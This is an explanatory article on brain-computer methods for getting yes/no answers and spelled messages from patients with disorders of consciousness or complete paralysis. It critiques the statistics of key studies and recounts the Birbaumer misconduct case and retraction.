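Oxygen-rich blood normally increases in an active brain region and oxygen-depleted blood decreases, but damaged brains may show the reverse. One study summarised by Kazazian and colleagues found this reversal during imagined movement in 43% of patients and 20% of healthy people. A program that looks only for the usual increase will miss these responses, and if patients answer no by resting, it will record a yes as a no.

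Two studies have used fNIRS to read brain-injured patients' answers to questions. In *Detecting Residual Awareness in Patients With Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked five minimally conscious patients to imagine moving for yes and to rest for no. They trained their program on six healthy people, then used it to read the patients' answers to five questions. Three patients showed the expected blood response, and one answered all five questions correctly, according to a 2025 review, *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy for the assessment and treatment of patients*.

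The other study, from 2023, included ten patients in the vegetative state and nine in the minimally conscious state. As a group, the minimally conscious patients showed more activity in the premotor cortex when the answer was yes but not when it was no. This average shows that some of them were probably doing the task, but it doesn't identify which ones. One vegetative patient also responded consistently.

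According to Kazazian and colleagues, no clinical guideline endorsed fNIRS for assessing these patients as of April 2026, and its use for communication remained largely experimental. They nevertheless consider it the most suitable kind of brain imaging for communicating with them, because staff can repeat the test at the bedside and a slow answer is acceptable if it is reliable. The evidence for reliability is still weak. Even the perfect score in Li's study could be due to chance, because if all five patients had been guessing, at least one would have got five out of five about 15% of the time. Asking that one patient another ten questions on a different day would have been more informative than testing several new patients.

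## Answering through electrical activity recorded from the scalp

EEG doesn't depend on slow changes in blood flow, so a patient could in principle answer within seconds and immediately hear how the computer had classified the answer. But the brain's response to one sound is usually only a few millionths of a volt, and other brain activity can easily hide it. Researchers have mostly tried to read answers either from the brain's response to sounds or touches that the patient is counting, or from electrical rhythms over the brain's movement areas, which change when the patient imagines moving.

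### Counting sounds and touches

When a person counts rare events, such as an occasional long beep among short ones, the voltage rises slightly about 300 milliseconds after each rare event. Researchers call this rise the P300 (P for positive). It is much weaker when the person ignores the beeps. If a patient hears one stream of sounds for yes and another for no, and counts the rare sounds only in the stream that matches his answer, that stream should produce the larger P300.

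A single P300 is usually too small to pick out, so the computer averages several to reduce the noise.

Some EEG interfaces show the options on a screen, which is little use to patients who can't control their gaze. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, cite a study in which four of six locked-in patients did no better than chance when they had to focus on one colour in a grid. Interfaces that present the options through sound or touch don't depend on gaze.

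Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2017), in *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients*, describe an EEG method that uses touch. The patient wears a small vibrating device on each wrist and counts the vibrations on one of them. A harder version adds a third device on the shoulder as a distraction. Once the computer can tell which wrist's vibrations the patient is counting, the patient can answer yes by counting those on one wrist and no by counting those on the other. The group also tried the method on completely locked-in patients, for whom claims based on EEG are much more contentious.

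Few brain-injured patients have progressed to answering questions this way. Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Command-Following and Communication With Vibro-Tactile P300 Brain-Computer Interface Tools*, tested 12 vegetative patients. According to a 2022 review, *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces for people with Disorders of Consciousness*, seven patients' brains responded differently to the wrist where they were asked to count vibrations when two devices were used, and five did so with three. Only two patients scored above 70% on the harder, three-device version and went on to questions. Because these two were selected for having the best scores of the 12, those scores partly reflect good luck and probably overstate how accurately the computer could read their answers.

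In a similar study described in the review, three of 12 vegetative patients reached significant accuracy. Accuracy was related to patients' CRS-R scores six months later but not to those at the time. The researchers concluded that success at the task might be a sign of later recovery, which would be useful to know even if the patient never answered a question.

Séguin and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which patients heard "yes", "no", "stop" and "go" in random order and counted one of the words. One patient with a disorder of consciousness got eight of 14 answers right when the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards. Random guessing would do at least that well about 40% of the time if the program chose only between yes and no, but about 1% of the time if it could pick any of the four words.

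### Yes in the right ear, no in the left

Séguin's own group developed a method that is easier to follow. A recorded voice repeats "yes" in the right ear and "no" in the left, alternating every quarter of a second. Each word plays 36 times, and six of those last 150 milliseconds instead of 100. To answer yes, the listener counts the longer yeses and ignores the left ear. One answer takes 18 seconds.

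The researchers first record 14 calibration blocks, in which they tell the person which ear to listen to. The program uses these recordings to find the combination of electrodes that best separates the person's responses to attended words from their responses to ignored ones. The calibration blocks serve the same purpose as the localizer scans in the 2010 study.

To read an answer, the program averages the responses to four kinds of sound: ordinary yeses, long yeses, ordinary noes and long noes. The ordinary words produce no P300, but attention also changes the response to them, and each ear hears 30 of them. For each kind of sound, the program estimates the probability that the person was listening to "yes". It then combines the four estimates by multiplying their odds.

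Suppose the four estimates are 60%, 70%, 55% and 65%, which are all weak evidence. The combined odds are

(0.60/0.40) × (0.70/0.30) × (0.55/0.45) × (0.65/0.35) ≈ 7.9,

or an 89% probability of yes. The multiplication assumes that errors in the four estimates are unrelated, so a cough that disturbed all four would make the program overconfident.

The program picks whichever answer has a probability above 50%, and a voice announces it, for example, "The selected answer is yes." The program therefore always gives an answer, even if the patient has fallen asleep. With a 95% threshold, it would give no answer in the example above.

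Séguin and colleagues asked 18 healthy people 50 simple questions each, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. The average accuracy was 86%. Ten people scored above 90%, and only one did no better than chance. Each answer took 18 seconds, which gives a rate of about 1.4 bits a minute, excluding the time taken to ask the question. That is roughly 13 times the rate of a five-minute fMRI scan at 90% accuracy.

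### Two patients out of seven

The researchers then tried the method with seven severely paralysed patients, three with locked-in syndrome from a brainstem injury and four with ALS. All seven could still signal yes and no in some other way, so they were clearly conscious and could say whether they had understood the task.

Two of the patients with ALS scored 100% over 30 blocks. None of the other five patients scored above chance, and two of them never took the test because their calibration failed twice.

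To keep the task simple, the researchers told the patients which ear to attend to instead of asking them questions. Thirty correct responses out of 30 is very strong evidence that these two patients could follow the instruction and that the computer could identify which ear they were attending to. It doesn't measure how accurately the patients could answer questions, because the researchers had chosen every response.

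During these two patients' tests, a fault made the announcements random after the tenth block, so they no longer depended on the patients' brain activity. The researchers discovered this only when they analysed the recordings later and found that the patients had continued to do the task correctly. If the researchers had been asking about pain, the patients would have given good answers while everyone in the room heard random ones. Mixing in a few questions with known answers throughout would probably have exposed the fault.

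A third patient with ALS shows that good calibration results don't guarantee accurate classification afterward. The program correctly classified 13 of 14 calibration blocks (93%), each tested after training that excluded it, but performed at chance in the 30 test blocks that followed. The researchers later reached up to 87% accuracy on the same patient's recordings by using fewer electrodes and different settings, but one session's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when they removed signals from eye movements and blinks.

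This patient may have been answering partly with the eyes, without meaning to. That would be a problem for a study of attention but not necessarily for communication, since a patient who can reliably move a muscle to say yes can still answer questions. Schiff and colleagues recommend trying muscle activity first, if any remains.

The other patients' failure is harder to explain. All seven could hear at least some of the long sounds, yet five showed no measurable brain response to the difference between long and ordinary ones. One patient had a facial spasm that contaminated the signal from every electrode, and ventilators and air-mattress pumps probably interfered with other recordings. The task also requires patients to ignore one voice while following another, and mild cognitive impairment is common in both ALS and locked-in syndrome. But these patients could all communicate by yes and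 no, and several could spell with a letter board, which takes some memory and concentration.

Séguin and colleagues suggest another possibility, that patients who lose their eye movements also find it harder to direct their attention. Three of the five unsuccessful patients showed no sign of normal rapid eye movements in their recordings, while everyone who controlled the interface did. The brain systems that direct attention overlap with those that plan eye movements, even when the person is only listening. If so, a method designed for people who can't use their eyes may work worst for them. Seven patients are too few to test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on results from healthy volunteers.

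### Imagining an arm or a foot

A patient can answer by imagining one movement for yes and another for no, which avoids having to separate two voices. When a person is at rest, cells in the brain's movement areas tend to synchronize, producing waves at about 8 to 12 cycles a second and faster ones at about 18 to 26. These waves, called sensorimotor rhythms, change when the person moves an arm or imagines how the movement feels, usually more on the side of the head opposite the arm.

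In 2026 du Bois and colleagues published one of the largest studies of this method, *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*. They worked with 42 patients in hospitals, care homes and private homes: 14 in the vegetative state, 17 in the minimally conscious state and 11 with locked-in syndrome, one of them completely locked in. Each patient imagined two movements, either of the left and right arms or of one arm and the feet. The researchers chose the pair with the help of families or clinicians and avoided movements that depended on injured parts of the brain.

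In a training run, a voice said the name of one of the two movements 60 times in random order, and the patient imagined that movement for five seconds each time. The program then looked for combinations of electrodes whose signal varied strongly during one movement and weakly during the other. It turned the strength of these signals into numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and combined them into a score:

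*d* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … − *a*.

The program sets the weights *w* and the constant *a* from the training trials so that *d* is usually positive for one movement and negative for the other. The further *d* is from zero, the more strongly it indicates the corresponding movement.

For feedback, the patient heard noise or music that moved towards one ear or the other according to the score, and moved further when the program's classification was more certain. A patient who imagined moving the left arm but heard the sound move right could try imagining the movement differently. The team had some reason to expect this to help. *Advancing the detection of hidden awareness following severe brain injury* describes work published in 2015 in which some minimally conscious patients learned to change their brain signals with feedback.

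The program also subtracted the average score over the previous 35 seconds, to stop slow drifts in the recording from pulling the sound to one side. This is sensible in training, where the two movements come up equally often. But when real questions are asked in quick succession, several true yeses in a row could push the next reading towards no.

### Forty-eight questions in ten minutes

The study had three phases. In the first two sessions, the researchers tested whether each patient could change the rhythms on request. Patients who passed then practised with feedback for four sessions, and most of them went on to questions.

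To pass, a patient needed a decoding accuracy above 70%, or one significantly higher during the task than just before it. The main test in this phase repeated the instruction for one movement 15 times in a row before switching to the other. Du Bois and colleagues acknowledge that such blocks can inflate accuracy, because a slow drift in the recording may be mistaken for a change of task. Researchers have argued that earlier EEG findings of command following were false positives, so some of the patients who passed may not have followed the instructions.

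A question run lasted 8 to 11 minutes and contained 48 yes-or-no questions from two of four categories: biographical facts, numbers and letters, basic logic, and the patient's present situation. A relative or carer had recorded the questions. After each one, the patient had five seconds to imagine the movement for yes or for no. Each question was asked once with a true ending and once with a false one, in random order.

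| Diagnosis | Recruited | Passed the first phase | Reached the questions | Question runs with accuracy significantly above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 14 | 8 | 6 | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Minimally conscious state | 17 | 13 | 12 | 51 of 112 (46%) |
| Locked-in syndrome | 11 | 10 | 10 | 88 of 124 (71%) |

These 293 runs contained about 14,000 questions, far more than anyone has asked such patients in a scanner. Du Bois and colleagues report average question accuracies of 76–78% for vegetative and minimally conscious patients and above 80% for locked-in patients. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that six patients diagnosed as vegetative were answering about three-quarters of the questions correctly, at a rate of one every 10 to 14 seconds.

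The paper describes the question-by-question analysis as a snapshot of one case per group, so the percentages shouldn't be read as averages over the 6, 12 and 10 patients in the table. The program also did not work out what the patients were saying and then check it against the truth.

### How the program reached 77%

For each run, the analysts tried up to 84 combinations of settings, such as which electrodes and frequencies to include. They reported the highest accuracy that any combination reached at any moment between 0.4 and seven seconds after the cue.

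Taking the highest of several scores raises the result even if the patient does nothing. Someone who guesses at 48 yes-or-no questions will get 50% right on average, but the score will typically vary by about seven percentage points. The best score from 20 independent sets of guesses would average about 63%.

When the researchers applied the same kind of analysis to the second just before the cue, accuracy was 54–65.5%. The 77% should therefore be compared with a baseline nearer 60% than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the accuracy before the cue could be real, because that second was also the end of the question, and a quick patient might already have started to answer.

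Even this comparison favours the task, because the analysts took one peak from a single second before the cue and the other from the 6.6 seconds after it, which gave the task period more chances to produce a high value by luck. They had also chosen the settings that worked best for the task period. The gap between 60% and 77% therefore exaggerates the evidence, although the task accuracy may still reflect real answers, and in the locked-in patients it probably does to a large extent.

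The program also needed the correct answers to learn. In six-fold cross-validation, it splits a run into six parts, learns from five and tests itself on the sixth, then repeats this until it has tested every part. With 48 questions, it learns from about 40 whose answers the analysts have supplied and tries to label the other eight. This is a legitimate way to find out whether yes and no trials differ, but a family that wants to know whether a patient is in pain can't supply that answer for training.

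The program would have to learn from questions about names and numbers, keep all its settings fixed, and then read the answer about pain in a later run. Du Bois and colleagues say that these patients' signals change so much between runs that accuracy within one run can't be assumed to carry over to another. Séguin's third ALS patient, for example, went from 93% accuracy in calibration to chance in the test.

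The program may also have learned to recognise something other than imagined movement. Each answer had the same movement throughout, so every true ending went with one movement and every false ending with the other. Suppose a woman called Anna hears "Is your name Anna?" and later "Is your name Claire?" Her brain may respond differently to the two names whether or not she tries to answer. Schiff and colleagues list several such automatic responses, including one to a person's own name and another, the N400, to words that don't fit. A program trained on true and false endings could detect that difference and get the right answer without any imagined movement.

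Du Bois and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they ignored the first 0.4 seconds after the cue and partly because a brief sound could not explain a sustained difference in brain activity. But the N400 comes about 0.4 seconds after a word, and a peak in accuracy doesn't require a sustained difference. Swapping the movements for yes and no halfway through would show whether the response is automatic, because an automatic response to a name would not change with the movements. The researchers plan to vary the code in future studies.

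The same doubt affects one of the more surprising results. Among runs with significant accuracy, the vegetative patients did slightly better on the questions than the minimally conscious patients (*p* = 0.049), and better than in their own training runs. The researchers suggest that hearing a familiar voice roused them. That may be right, but they didn't test a stranger's voice for comparison, and the question runs differed from training in other ways too. The result also leaves out more than half of the vegetative patients' question runs.

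Du Bois and colleagues were mostly asking whether accuracy differed between kinds of question, which might show what a patient can still understand, so their study should not be judged mainly as a test of communication. They say researchers still need to test whether patients can reliably give a single yes or no, and suggest that averaging over repeated questions might allow slow communication.

That suggestion is promising because five repeats of a question would take only about a minute, compared with 25 minutes in the 2010 scanner protocol. If a patient's accuracy on a new question were 77%, and the errors were independent, the majority of five answers would be right 92% of the time. Researchers could test these assumptions by fixing the program after one run and using it to read the next, without telling the analysts the correct answers.

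### Moving a tone in intensive care

A group led by the neurologist Jan Claassen at Columbia University in New York has tried live EEG control much earlier, while patients are still in intensive care. In *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting* (Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021), the group asked 18 patients and five healthy volunteers to control a beeping tone by opening and closing a hand. All the volunteers and five of the 14 conscious patients succeeded, including one patient with paralysed limbs who did it without moving. None of the four unconscious patients succeeded.

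This system is self-paced, meaning the person can act at any time instead of only after a cue. That could eventually matter a lot to a patient who wants to call for help.

In 2026 Claassen's group reported in the journal *Brain* that it had tested a similar system on 41 patients who were unresponsive after a recent brain injury. The patients already wore EEG electrodes for routine monitoring. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes how a recorded voice asked them to change the rate of the beeps by trying to open and close their hands. A bedside computer analysed the EEG and adjusted the beeps in real time. The voice encouraged patients when the rate changed and congratulated them when they reached the target.

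*Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (Lenz, 2026) reports that 13 of the 41 patients (32%) succeeded. With so few patients, all from one hospital, the true rate among similar patients could be from about 20% to 47%. The 13 included every patient in whom a separate examination had found cognitive motor dissociation. Any others among the 13 may have been aware in a way that examination missed, or the tone may have reached the target by chance.

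The agreement with the separate examination is good evidence that many of the successes were real. Lenz also reports that patients who controlled the tone were much more likely to regain consciousness and independence. This would make sense if they had been aware, but a less damaged brain might both recover better and produce a signal that is easier for the computer to use.

These patients showed that they could control a signal, but nobody asked them a question. The researchers set the target, as Owen did in 2006 when he told the young woman to imagine tennis. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026), Claassen calls the system "only a first step".

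Claassen wants patients to be able to tell their doctors whether they are in pain or hungry. The simplest way would be to let faster beeps mean yes and slower beeps mean no, starting with questions the family can answer. Both answers should require the patient to change the tone deliberately, so that sleep is not mistaken for a no.

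## Completely locked-in patients with ALS: claims, reanalysis and retraction

Researchers have to find out whether a brain-injured patient is aware before they can question the patient. They usually assume that completely locked-in patients with ALS are aware, because many of these patients could still spell out sentences with their eyes a few months or years earlier. When a recording from such a patient shows no response, researchers tend to suspect a problem with the method before they question the patient's awareness.

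In 1999 the neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer, of the University of Tübingen in Germany, and his colleagues showed that a locked-in person could communicate by changing their EEG. Later interfaces worked for other locked-in patients, but not for completely locked-in patients, who had lost the last of their eye movements. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* mentions only one person with ALS who had an implanted interface while going from locked-in to completely locked-in, and that person could not communicate reliably with it either.

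### Why intention might fade

In 2008 Birbaumer and the psychologist Andrea Kübler proposed that complete paralysis might gradually extinguish goal-directed thought. On this view, people keep forming intentions because acting on them gets results, but when a completely paralysed woman wants to turn over, nothing happens, however often she tries. Birbaumer told Popular Science, in *Device reads brain activity to help locked-in people communicate*, that "what the brain learns is that intention has no sense anymore".

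The support for this theory came largely from experiments on rats. Early studies had suggested that rats paralysed with the drug curare could learn to control involuntary body functions for a reward, but later studies failed to reproduce the result. If paralysed rats can't learn this way, perhaps paralysed people can't learn to control a brain-computer interface. Birbaumer's own group called the theory highly speculative, because nobody had data on how completely locked-in people think.

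Other explanations are less drastic. Paralysed eyes dry out and vision fails, so patients cannot use an interface with a screen. *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback* describes recordings in which one patient's deep sleep was fragmented, so researchers may often have been questioning a dozing patient. ALS can also impair thinking directly.

The diagnosis can't show which explanation is right. The completely locked-in state has no accepted clinical definition, and in practice clinicians apply the term when a patient has no means of communication left. They would give the same diagnosis to a patient who has lost the ability to form intentions and to one who has only lost control of the last useful muscle.

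### Thinking yes and thinking no

An easier task might help if effort was the problem, so Birbaumer's group asked patients to listen to a statement and think "yes" or "no". They compared this to nodding automatically during a conversation. They measured the blood response with fNIRS, and in 2014 they reported that a completely locked-in woman with ALS had answered simple factual questions this way, along with some questions whose answers only she knew.

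*Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to four patients, including the same woman. The researchers visited them at home for a few days each month. In a nine-minute session, the patient heard 20 sentences, such as "Your husband's name is Joachim", in the voice of a relative or carer. Ten were true and ten were false. After each sentence, the patient thought "ja, ja" or "nein, nein" for 15 seconds, then rested for five. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the two responses using signals from 20 channels over the front and middle of the head.

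If a patient's accuracy exceeded a chance threshold in three training sessions in a row, the researchers began online sessions, in which the computer announced how it had classified each answer, with messages such as "Your answer was recognized as yes." After successful sessions with known answers, they asked questions whose answers they could not check.

Imagining playing tennis and imagining walking around a house use different parts of the brain, so there was good reason to expect different scans. Chaudhary and colleagues, however, said they had no physiologically plausible explanation for why thinking "yes" and thinking "no" should change blood flow differently. The brain might also react differently to true and false sentences without the patient deciding to answer. Such a reaction could still be useful for asking about pain, but the patient could not choose to withhold an answer.

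### What "over 70%" meant

The published summary gave a correct response rate of over 70%. These are the figures for the online sessions:

| Patient | Age | Sentences heard | Sentences in sessions that beat the chance threshold | Average accuracy in those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, the woman from 2014 | 68 | 200 | 120 | 78.6% |
| G, a woman | 76 | 160 | 80 | 78.8% |
| B, a man | 61 | 120 | 120 | 75.8% |
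| W, a woman on the verge of complete paralysis | 24 | 80 | 20 | 70.0% |

The last column leaves out every session that did not beat chance, including half of patient G's. The threshold was up to 70%, or 14 correct out of 20, so the average of the remaining sessions could hardly be lower. A program that guessed at random would average 72% if the researchers counted only its sessions with at least 14 correct answers.

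The number of sessions that beat the threshold is more informative. With 20 sentences per session, 17 of 28 sessions did so, whereas guessing would be expected to produce one or two. If the reported counts were right, chance could not explain them.

The paper's other measurements give some reason for doubt. The researchers ran the same kind of analysis on the patients' EEG and eye movements during training, and concluded that neither signal was good enough for communication. Yet they reported EEG results above the chance threshold on 19 of 49 days, and eye-movement results above it on 25. Chance alone should produce about two or three such days. Some patients may still have been able to move their eyes a little, in which case they were not completely locked in, or the analysis may have mistaken noise for answers.

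### "I love to live"

Patients F, G and B each had two online sessions of open questions, which only they could answer, such as whether they had back pain. Patient W had none because her accuracy was low and the researchers thought she was in a difficult emotional state. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Patients with locked in syndrome may be able communicate after all*, all four repeatedly answered yes to "Are you happy?", but the original paper describes answers about quality of life from only three.

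The three patients' answers were strikingly positive. Birbaumer told PLOS, the journal's publisher, that he hoped more patients would "decide for life" when they could no longer breathe without a ventilator. Many people with ALS have to decide whether to go on a ventilator, so an error in the study's results could have affected many patients who weren't in it.

The researchers suggested several ways to judge an answer that nobody could confirm. It might fit the circumstances, as when a patient with an open wound reports pain. It might also stay the same over weeks, seem right to the family, or agree with a related answer. For the last check, they suggested comparing "I love to live" with "I rarely feel sad". But a contented patient would answer yes to both, so this pair could not expose a bias towards yes. Replacing the second statement with "I am often sad" would have done so.

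Chaudhary and colleagues also proposed treating an answer as sufficiently certain if the patient gave it seven times out of ten over a long period. Ten coin tosses produce at least seven heads or at least seven tails about 34% of the time, so random readings would produce, on average, about one "certain" answer for every three questions a family asked this way.

Terra Daily's *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* (2017) reports that one family asked whether the patient would agree to his daughter marrying her boyfriend, Mario, and the answer came out as no nine times out of ten. Ten coin tosses split nine to one or more unevenly only about 2% of the time, so this is better evidence of his answer than seven out of ten would be. It would still be weak evidence if the program had been biased towards no that week.

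### Twenty channels and one patient

Martin Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher in informatics at Tübingen, reanalysed the recordings the group had made public. *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (Spüler, 2019) reported no difference between yes and no in any of the four patients' recordings.

His main criticism concerned the order in which the group had averaged its data. Suppose that a patient has three sessions and that three channels record the difference between her yes and no responses. These numbers are invented:

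| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Session 2 | −4.1 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| Session 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Average over sessions | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

The results vary greatly between sessions, and in the second session the difference is reversed. But the three channels nearly always give similar results, because they are on the same head and pick up much of the same blood flow.

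A *t* test compares an average difference with the scatter in the data. If analysts average over the sessions first, they test only the bottom row. Its three values are all close to 1, so the scatter is tiny and the difference looks overwhelming (*t* ≈ 52). If they average over the channels first, they test the session values 5, −4 and 2. The average is still 1, but the scatter is so large that the difference could easily be due to chance (*t* ≈ 0.4).

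Families need to know whether yes and no will differ again at the next session, so the difference should be judged against the variation between sessions. Chaudhary and colleagues instead averaged over trials and then sessions, and ran the test across their 20 channels. Agreement among channels can show that yes and no differed in the recorded sessions, but not that they will generally differ. When Spüler averaged over channels first, the difference was not significant for any patient.

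Spüler also checked the group's method by shuffling the labels, so that the "yes" and "no" sets were each a random mixture of both kinds of recording. A sound test should then have found a significant difference only about 5% of the time, by chance. The group's method found one in all ten of his shuffles. It would apparently have found one between almost any two sets of recordings, so its significant result for the real labels was not evidence that the "yes" and "no" recordings differed.

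Spüler acknowledged that averaging over channels could hide a response confined to one small area of the brain. He therefore also tested each channel separately, and again found nothing.

### From 39 good days to none

The program might have been able to read the answers even though the significance test was invalid. Spüler checked this separately by training and testing a similar program on each day's recordings, using ten-fold cross-validation.

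| | Chaudhary and colleagues (2017) | Spüler (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between yes and no | Significant in all four patients | Significant in none |
| Days on which accuracy beat chance | 39 of 49 training days | 0 of 42 days |
| Average accuracy | About 70%, counting only results above chance | 49.4%, counting every day |

An average of 49.4% is what guessing would produce. Over 42 days, with a 5% significance threshold, guessing should have produced about two statistically significant days, and it would produce none about one time in nine.

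Spüler could not repeat the original analysis exactly because the paper left out some of the program's settings. He also could not explain how the group had obtained over 70% accuracy in the online sessions. The group had mistakenly published data from only 28 of patient F's 58 sessions, and *Correction* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2018) added a link to the rest.

Spüler also doubted the 2014 case, which used the same approach with the same patient. Guger and colleagues had claimed that completely locked-in patients could use the group's vibrating wrist devices, but they based this on ten trials and did no statistical test. Spüler found that the accuracies were not significantly above chance. With ten yes-or-no trials, a patient needs nine correct answers to meet the usual 5% standard, since someone guessing would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time.

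Finally, Spüler questioned whether these patients were fully aware. Their strongest EEG rhythm had slowed to about 6 to 8 cycles a second, below the usual range for a relaxed, awake adult. He suggested this might reflect impaired thinking or an altered state of consciousness, which would explain why every interface had failed.

### The authors' reply

Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer defended the original findings in a response published alongside Spüler's commentary in April 2019. They argued that channels should be kept separate because each one covers a different part of the brain. That is a reasonable way to look for a local response, and Spüler recommended it too, but it doesn't answer his objection that they had treated 20 related channels as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

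The group's best argument was that sleep could have distorted Spüler's results. Completely locked-in patients doze for much of the day, and a program trained on recordings of a sleeping patient learns nothing useful. Spüler had mixed each day's sessions together at random, so one session with a sleepy patient could have spoiled the others. This could well lower the accuracy, but it seems unlikely to have reduced the number of good days from 39 to zero. The group had also checked the EEG for large slow waves before each session to avoid questioning a sleeping patient.

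The response also presented three analyses of patient B's recordings to show that different methods can give different results. That is true, but it is a reason to choose the method before seeing the results and to test it on new recordings.

The reply was stronger on awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues pointed out that EEG rhythms can slow for reasons unrelated to consciousness, and suggested that one reason might be breathing through a tube in the neck instead of the nose. They warned that it was medically dangerous to treat a slow rhythm as a sign that a patient is not conscious.

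The engineer Reinhold Scherer commented on both sides in the same journal in *Thought-based interaction* (2019). He blamed the dispute largely on missing detail and thought different program settings were probably one main reason the accuracies differed. He recommended training a program on earlier recordings and testing it on later ones, as would happen in real use. With ten trials of each kind, he considered an accuracy below 80% likely to be random. By that standard, few of the 2017 study's online sessions would have been convincing on their own.

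### The misconduct findings

Spüler had also alleged scientific misconduct in April 2018. The University of Tübingen found misconduct by both Birbaumer and Chaudhary in June 2019. According to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, the university's concerns included selective use of data, missing data, undisclosed data and scripts, and possible distortion of the results through incorrect analysis.

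The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, announced its own findings in September, in *Scientific Misconduct* (2019). It identified three misrepresentations in the 2017 paper:

- The researchers had not filmed all of the patients' sessions, although they had written that they had.
- They had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, which gave an impression of more detailed data than they had.
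- They had left out numerous data from all the patients without making this sufficiently clear.

The last finding matters for every count in the paper. Chaudhary and colleagues had written that they eliminated no sessions from the analysis, "thus no bias for selecting" successful ones. If they left out data, readers could not tell from the paper whether 17 of 28 sessions was a fair count. The DFG also found a misrepresentation in the data published with the 2019 response.

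The German Research Foundation (DFG) barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants or serving as a reviewer for five years, and Chaudhary for three. It asked both to retract the two papers and said it would reclaim grant money from Birbaumer.

The DFG's findings concerned how the researchers had handled and described their data, not whether completely locked-in patients can communicate through fNIRS. Spüler's reanalysis is the better evidence on that question. According to Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, an independent expert commissioned by the DFG confirmed the reanalysis.

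Birbaumer accepted that he had been unable to refute the allegations but stood by his studies. He said that carers often had to interrupt the filming, for example to suction saliva from a patient's mouth, and that the team had not uploaded data it could not analyse. Such interruptions are plausible when filming someone on a ventilator at home, but readers still need to know how many there were, and whether the researchers decided to discard a session before or after they saw its accuracy.

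In October 2019 *PLOS Biology* published an *Expression of Concern* (2019), warning that the study's data and conclusions might be unreliable. In December it published a *Retraction* (2019) of the 2017 paper and a separate retraction of the authors' response.

Birbaumer sued the DFG in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2022. According to the DFG (2022), they agreed that it had conducted its procedure properly and that the sanctions would end on 1 January 2023, more than a year and a half early. The court made no final decision about the misconduct allegations, and each side kept its own opinion on them. Birbaumer had told the news site STAT that he had won and that the retraction would have to be lifted. The DFG publicly rejected this, and the agreed statement does not restore either paper.

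### Controlling a tone with a few nerve cells

The settlement came just as Birbaumer and Chaudhary published a very different study, *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). It described a man in his thirties with ALS who spelled whole sentences through electrodes in his brain.

The patient had used an eye tracker until 2017, then a letter board, then a speller that detected his eye movements electrically. He last used that speller successfully in February 2019. While he could still move his eyes, he had consented to an implant, and a family judge visited him before approving it. In March 2019 surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in his motor cortex, one in the hand area and one in the supplementary motor area, which is active in fMRI when people imagine playing tennis.

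Attempts to communicate with him failed for almost three months. The day after the operation, the researchers asked him questions with known answers, and he tried to respond with the eye movements he had used before, but they found no usable signal. Asking him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot gave no consistent response either.

On day 86 the researchers changed the method and let him hear the activity of his nerve cells as a tone. A computer counted how often cells near a few chosen electrodes fired and converted the count to a pitch between 120 and 480 hertz. The researchers played a high or low target tone and asked him to match it, without telling him how. He could change the pitch on the first day, and on day 98 he matched a target.

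A high tone then meant yes and a low tone meant no. He typically had to hold the tone beyond a threshold for about half a second. If he reached neither threshold in time, the computer did not record an answer, so sleep would not usually be mistaken for a no.

To spell, he listened to a voice reading out groups of letters, accepted one group, and then chose a letter from it. On the first three days he correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's. From day 106 he could also compose his own messages. He asked for a head massage, for socks but no shirt at night, and for soup, curry and beer through his feeding tube. He told his small son that he loved him and asked whether he wanted to watch *Robin Hood*.

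### Why the sentences are convincing

The team tried the speller on 107 days and got intelligible text on 44 of them. Selecting only the successful days would be a serious problem with yes-or-no answers, because random answers look like real ones and some days will score well by chance. But random letters would almost never spell out a German request for a head massage, so the sentences are much better evidence than any accuracy figure in the 2017 paper.

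The study has weaknesses. Three of its authors judged which text was intelligible, although independent raters would have been better. Relatives or experimenters helped to settle the meaning of misspelled phrases. The experimenters also chose the electrodes, adjusted the settings by hand during the day, and could see the text as it appeared. It seems very unlikely that this produced whole sentences, such as those about soup, but it could more easily have affected a doubtful word.

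The messages were useful partly because he chose the subject. A family limited to yes-or-no questions might never have thought to ask whether he wanted more gel on his eyes. His family could also check many of his requests by acting on them, for example by raising his head and waiting to see whether he complained.

Spelling was very slow, at about one character a minute (5,747 characters in 5,338 minutes on the intelligible days). The review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS whose implant decoded attempted speech accurately enough for conversation over more than eight months. But Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) report in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* that this person could still move their eyes and neck. In the completely locked-in man, only a few electrodes picked up cells that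 he could control. The researchers could not say whether the cause was the equipment, the disease or the long absence of movement.

### Matching tones did not guarantee spelling

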